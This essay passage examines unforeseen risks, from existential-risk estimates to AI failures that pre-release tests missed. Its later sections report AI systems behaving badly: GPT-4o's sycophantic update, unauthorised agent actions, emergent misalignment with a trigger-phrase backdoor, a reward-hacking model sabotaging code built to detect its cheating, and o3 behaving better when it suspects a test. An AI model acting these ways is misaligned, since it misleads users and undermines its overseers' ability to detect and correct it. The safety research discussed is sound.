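Teaching people about probability helps a little. Slovic and colleagues had people choose the more common of two causes of death and state the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99 per cent of the time but were right only 73 per cent. Nearly a third wrongly gave odds above 50 to 1 that murder was more common than suicide. The researchers then gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on odds and overconfidence. That group still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the questions, and got 17 per cent of those wrong.

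The researchers also offered people a bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. In the basic version, each answer gave the player a 1-in-51 chance of winning $1, and each wrong answer lost the player $1. Someone with 17 wrong answers in 100 would have lost $17 and won about $2. Most people were eager to play, and the researchers returned the money afterwards.

More specific prompts seem to work better. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that people judged their own accuracy better after writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong. In *Known Unknowns* (2017), Daniel Walters and colleagues asked people to consider what they didn't know before stating their confidence. This reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative answer. It had little effect on topics where people hadn't been overconfident, so it didn't just lower confidence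 on every topic.

But these people could work out which facts they lacked. Prompting somebody about a danger that nobody has conceived of is much harder. In another experiment, men with experience of planning searches considered a fictional missing person. Those who first thought about five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. The prompt helped them take account of possibilities that somebody else had already listed.

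### What experts put under "unforeseen"

Ord gave his estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which MichaelDickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, compares with an earlier set. They are chances of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
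| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war. He meant the figures only as rough orders of magnitude and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90 for unforeseen risks. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he discussed how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI had changed, but he didn't give a new estimate for unforeseen risks.

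In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" much lower, at 1 in 1,000 over a century. But they gave nuclear war only 1 in 20,000, so they too thought unknown dangers were more threatening, by a factor of 20. The two sets of estimates differ much more in the size of the risks than in their ranking.

In 2020, MichaelDickens looked for other numerical estimates of unknown existential risks and found none. A commenter who kept a database of such estimates didn't know of any either. Two estimates are too few to establish a consensus, and their rough agreement on the ranking could come from shared assumptions.

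### Whether undiscovered dangers are likely to be larger

Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed nuclear weapons, since nobody discovered fission until 1938, as well as engineered pandemics and AI. These three risks account for most of the risk in his table.

MichaelDickens extends the argument with a trend in Ord's list. Natural dangers, which people have always faced, are the smallest. Those that arrived with twentieth-century technology are larger, and those that depend on future technology are the largest. If the trend continues, dangers that nobody has discovered yet could be larger still. He finds the argument compelling but is no more than 50 per cent confident in it.

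One reply is that estimates for new dangers are simply noisier. Suppose every danger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Experts estimate the old dangers correctly but are wrong by a factor of ten about each new one, too high half the time and too low the other half. Their estimates for the new dangers would average about 1 in 200, five times the true risk, even though the experts have no tendency to exaggerate.

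Better evidence may later bring such estimates down. Ord notes that humanity's long survival lowers the estimate for asteroids but not for new technologies. A calculation can also lower an estimate, as it did for the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. That danger isn't on Ord's list, and leaving out dismissed dangers makes recently discovered risks look more dangerous as a group than they were.

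Noise alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, since Ord's figure for AI is 100,000 times his figure for asteroids. MichaelDickens also doubts that most of human history is a good guide to a world with modern technology, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. But the trend depends heavily on the estimates for AI and engineered pandemics. Anyone who thinks those two are far too high has little reason to extrapolate from them.

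An estimate can also be reasonable even if it will probably fall. Suppose a new technology has a 1-in-10 chance of destroying civilisation this century. There is then a 9-in-10 chance that people in 2100 will look back on it as less dangerous than it seemed. A commenter on MichaelDickens's essay similarly argues that surviving several advanced technologies would be evidence that the next is less dangerous, but that people don't have that evidence yet.

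Stefan Schubert suggests in the same discussion that Ord's categories may be broad enough to cover most possible dangers, so that the surprises will be new routes to catastrophe within them. Nuclear winter was such a surprise. Scientists did not propose until the early 1980s, nearly 40 years after the first bombs, that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun. People already feared that nuclear war could end the world, but for other reasons, some of which turned out to be weak. As with the ozone hole, whether nuclear winter counts as unforeseen depends on how finely one divides the list.

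MichaelDickens tried to write a complete list of categories of risk. He gave up after about a dozen entries, such as "global loss of motivation to reproduce", because categories that broad didn't help him find the sources of risk or estimate their size. He thinks further searching could find dangers that are already possible, but probably not those that depend on future technology. A commenter disagrees about future technology, because people identified the risks from AI and nanotechnology before either was advanced enough to cause a catastrophe.

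Ord does not give unforeseen risks a higher figure, mainly because he expects people to take more care by the time new technologies arrive. His reasoning is close to Schubert's warning about sleepwalk bias. MichaelDickens replies that people may take that care only because somebody worries about unknown risks now.

### A tournament with no entry for unnamed causes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, both overall and from particular causes, and tried to persuade one another. The median answers included:

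| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The tournament had no separate question about causes that nobody had named, and estimating their risk by subtraction may not be reliable. The three named causes add up to 0.46 per cent for the superforecasters and 4.55 per cent for the experts. Subtracting these from each group's total risk would leave more than half of the superforecasters' total and about a quarter of the experts' for everything else.

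Subtracting the median forecast for each named danger from the median total can leave a risk from unnamed causes that no forecaster believes in. Suppose three forecasters think there are only two dangers. The first gives them 6 and 0 per cent, the second 0 and 6, and the third 1 and 1, so their totals are 6, 6 and 2 per cent. The median is 1 per cent for each danger and 6 per cent for the total, which leaves 4 per cent for unnamed causes. The subtraction has to be done separately for each forecaster.

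In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what happened. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts were clearly more accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters who expected more long-term risk were about as accurate on short-term questions as those who expected less.

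These scores are little evidence of how well either group would judge unnamed dangers, because every short-term question named the event in advance. A future tournament could borrow the design of the car experiment by giving half the forecasters a shorter list of causes and asking everybody for a figure for "anything else". If the forecasters with the shorter list didn't raise that figure enough to cover the missing causes, the organisers would at least know that the list was influencing the answers.

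### Making decisions with such numbers

The wording of a question can change estimates of even familiar dangers a hundredfold. In a 1980 study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who were asked how many die out of every 100,000 who have a heart attack typically said about 13,000. Others were asked how many survive for each one who dies, and their answers implied only 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was about 16,000. A single estimate of the risk from unforeseen catastrophes is unlikely to be more reliable.

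Comparing two numbers from the same source is safer, because some of the errors may cancel out. Suppose a government can spend either on general preparations that cut unforeseen risk by 1 per cent, or on diplomacy that cuts the risk from nuclear war by 10 per cent. On Ord's figures, the preparations reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 3,000 and the diplomacy by 1 in 10,000. On Pamlin and Armstrong's figures, the reductions are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000. The preparations reduce the risk more on both sets of figures, although the sizes of the reductions differ greatly between them. If the government took its nuclear figure from Ord and its unforeseen figure from Pamlin and Armstrong, the diplomacy would look ten times better.

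The choice also depends on how much general preparations would reduce a risk nobody can describe. If they reduced the risk by only 0.1 per cent, the diplomacy would be the better choice on both sets of figures.

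## AI systems: what tests caught and what they missed

AI makes up most of the risk in Ord's table, and companies are building more capable systems every few months. They test each new model before release, and some have published reports of problems their tests missed. These reports are useful because they record which problems people had thought of, which they had measured and which could stop a release.

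### What the market pays for

Nielsen expects AI companies to prevent the harms that their customers would notice. In 2016 Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter, and it quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this failure gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to develop ways of suppressing such behaviour. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask and doesn't embarrass them, so the market rewards this work.

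Tay probably mattered less than he suggests. The 2017 paper that made RLHF well known tested it on video games and simulated robots, and the researchers wanted a way to train systems towards goals that are hard to write down. But demand for well-behaved chatbots helps explain why companies later spent so much on the method.

Nielsen expects the market to do much worse when a harm stays hidden inside models for years, or when it comes from the whole field's progress and nobody can attribute it to one company. A company will take credit for a new drug that its biological model helped design, but he doubts it will take responsibility if somebody uses a similar model to design a weapon.

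He doesn't think safeguards inside a model can solve this, because people who can download the model can often remove them with further training. He compares the effort to making matches safe. Societies control fire mainly through building codes, materials and alarms, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. Match companies have little reason to pay for any of that.

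However, builders knew what fire does before they wrote fire codes. In his 2024 essay, Nielsen gives three reasons why nobody can describe the dangers of superintelligence in the same detail. First, any route to catastrophe that a person can describe today didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. Second, a convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe, as with Schubert's self-defeating predictions. Third, responsible people don't publish instructions for causing one. These reasons are all reasonable, but they make his fear hard to test, since he would expect a lack of convincing scenarios whether or not the danger was real.

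### Failures that companies fixed quickly

Optimists can point to a good record of repairs. Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day. In February 2023 its Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist it loved him, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. A year later Google paused Gemini's ability to draw people after it produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions.

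The quick repairs are good examples of the safety loop, but Nielsen predicts them too, so they aren't evidence against his view. All these chatbot failures were immediate, public and embarrassing to a particular company. Only a case where the harm was slow or hard to see could distinguish between the two views.

### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early statement of the worry that AI will improve what people can easily measure while harming what they can't. Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on RLHF, argued that it's easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Managers and governments already have this problem, as the multitask model shows, but he expected AI to make it much worse.

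In his scenario, nothing dramatic happens at first. People really get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether things are going well. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others. The usual signs of trouble would also be less useful, because one of the systems' goals is to make things look prosperous.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply by a reader who doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, restates the argument as two separate problems. Progress on goals that are hard to measure may lag behind, which would be a disappointment. Developers may also pursue an easy measure so aggressively that it stops tracking what people want (Goodhart's law), which could do active harm.

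Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, but it had few benchmarks outside programming and mathematics to test this.

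Christiano's larger prediction, that people gradually lose control of a world that looks prosperous, is much harder to check, because we would see a few good years whether he is right or wrong.

### The update that users liked

The clearest example of the second problem is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

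OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. It had also begun rewarding the model when users clicked a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The company's standard tests of behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing a small number of users who had the new version with others who had the old one, and those with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. But the company did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release, and its managers gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague misgivings.

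An A/B test could go wrong here. Suppose, with invented figures, that each version handles 10,000 conversations, and in 100 of them the user is planning something dangerous.

| | Old version | Agreeable version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations that users liked | 7,920 of 9,900 | 8,118 of 9,900 |
| Dangerous plans the model argued against | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Conversations about dangerous plans that users liked | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
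| Overall approval | 79.6% | 81.8% |

The agreeable version gets higher approval, partly because users with dangerous plans like being told the plans are good. Even if all 100 of those users had disliked it, its approval would still have been 81.2 per cent, so an average over all users is a poor way to detect a harm that affects one conversation in a hundred.

By Sunday, two days after releasing the update, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The programmer Simon Willison found that explanation thin, but in Willison (2025) he welcomed OpenAI's later, longer one and compared it to a good report on a computer outage.

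OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems such as deception, hallucination (making things up) and personality flaws could now block a release, even if testers' impressions were the only evidence. It promised to give those impressions more weight and to consider letting volunteers try some models early.

Sycophancy was a known but neglected risk rather than an unknown unknown. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that five leading AI assistants were sycophantic, and that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. People knew how to measure the problem, but nobody had made the measurement a condition of release.

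### The harm that took longer to count

Emotional dependence on ChatGPT was a less visible risk than flattery. OpenAI had researchers studying it, but in April 2025 their work wasn't part of the release process. The company said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its safety work.

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests.

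This is some evidence against Nielsen, because OpenAI measured a harm that was slow and private. But before it published its count, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company and newspapers were reporting similar cases, so the harm was already visible, at least to lawyers and journalists. Not all customers were asking for more caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model that August, so many protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

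OpenAI could correct the sycophantic update in a day because it had kept the old version and nothing important depended on the new one. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that going back might not always be possible. If people delegate most of the world's work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they will have nothing to go back to, and the AI systems may be able to stop them from trying. Recognizing the problem at that stage would do little to help people fix it.

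### Bad code and bad advice

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Jan Betley and colleagues were studying whether AI models could describe their own habits. Unexpectedly, a model they had trained to write insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned with human values, so they investigated.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world or what a bored person might try. It sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to how common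 the behaviour was.

Models trained on secure code behaved normally. Models trained on the same insecure code also behaved normally almost always when the user in the examples had requested it for a security class. The flaws alone therefore don't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something like an intention to harm the user and applied it to subjects unrelated to programming.

Anyone who thought to look for the problem could have detected it easily. If a model gives bad answers 6 per cent of the time, asking it 50 questions has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. But a developer who had trained a model to write code would naturally test its code, and might not think to ask it other questions. Betley's team also made a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the question. Without the phrase, it gave bad answers less than 0.1 per cent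 of the time, so an ordinary test could easily have missed the problem.

We have unusually good evidence that this danger was unlisted. Before publication, the researchers surveyed experts on what they expected, and the experts did not predict the result. Researchers rarely check this beforehand, and doing so removes most of the usual doubt about whether someone had warned of the danger and been ignored.

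Once people knew about emergent misalignment, they studied it very quickly:

- In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Their models misbehaved up to 40 per cent of the time, and some were small enough for almost any laboratory to run.
- The same month, OpenAI found a pattern inside an affected model that resembled its representation of villainous characters. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.
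- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in other ways. In 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven. Patterns of activity inside the model before the narrow training could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

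Anthropic's result matters most for the measurement claim because the problem began with a score. The model cheated to pass the tests, and its bad behaviour spread to other situations. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversations like those in the training but still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a company that checked only the conversations would have thought the problem solved. Surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading.

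Even a large improvement in test results may be partly an effect of being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that a new training method had reduced covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of trials to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that such reasoning makes models behave better. Some of the fall could therefore come from the model recognising tests, much as the air around some American pollution monitors is cleaner on the one day in six when they take readings.

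So one unknown unknown became a measured problem within a year, at little cost, and apparently before it hurt anybody. The salmon biologists needed two decades to get that far. AI researchers have an advantage because they can copy a model, retrain it and question it as often as they like. But nobody has a log of such discoveries sorted by kind, so researchers can't use Good-Turing estimation to predict how many more to expect.

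### Named risks and everything else

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework that sets out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. OpenAI's April 2025 revision tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To be included, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden to stop or impossible to undo.

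The requirement that a risk be measurable is a written policy of the kind Nielsen worries about. It is a reasonable requirement for a company, because nobody can decide when a model has crossed a threshold without some way to measure the risk. But a danger that nobody can measure gets no threshold, and slow harms are unlikely to meet the last condition. OpenAI put some less developed concerns on a second list for research, including that a model might deliberately do badly on tests. In the first version of its framework, in 2023, OpenAI had also promised to keep searching for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk.

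Companies also change which risks they track. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks and left it to its other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies could read the same research, so whether a risk is listed depends on judgement as well as evidence.

Unlisted problems get much looser treatment. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it tests extensively for known severe risks before release but relies partly on real-world use to reveal subtler or newer ones. At the time, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination, but used those results mainly to track progress.

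Learning from use is reasonable if the first harms are small and somebody notices them. OpenAI's A/B tests expose a small group of users first. But in this case the company mostly recorded whether those users were pleased, which was the wrong thing to measure, and then released the model to hundreds of millions of people.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks in a structured way and report serious incidents. The duty to search is hard to enforce because a regulator can check whether a company ran a named test much more easily than it can judge how hard the company searched.

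### Abilities that are outrunning the tests

Researchers are also finding it harder to measure what AI systems can do. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's results for public models and concludes that their abilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

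METR keeps having to add harder tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But timing a week-long task requires a skilled person to spend a week on it. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the newest collection are estimates.

Independent checks suggest that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR treats human task times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that size shifts the date on which models reach a given horizon by about four months, which matters if a company plans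 to add safeguards when models reach that horizon.

A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

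A computer can check the answers to all these tasks. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

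This is roughly the lag that Christiano expected, but performance on the harder tasks is improving too. METR has only a few of these tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz says they are much harder to study and quantify, so some of the apparent lag could be a failure to detect progress. The weakness at designing tests is still worrying, because finding unlisted dangers requires new tests more than faster ways to run the old ones.

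Real work may differ even more from the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Faisal reports that Naam's estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Employees may give models vaguer tasks than a benchmark does, or tasks that require knowledge the models don't have, and experts disagree about what the gap means. If both measures grew at the same pace, a factor of 33 would mean that real work lagged the benchmark by only about 18 months, but Naam finds that the real-work measure grew much more slowly between June and October.

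Unlike a factory, which wants a low pollution reading, an AI company benefits from a long time horizon because it attracts customers and investors. Measuring time horizons therefore encourages companies to improve on METR's tasks, but not to reduce any danger that comes with greater ability.

Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports that the assessment put the speedup at possibly a factor of two. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't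 judge which one is right.
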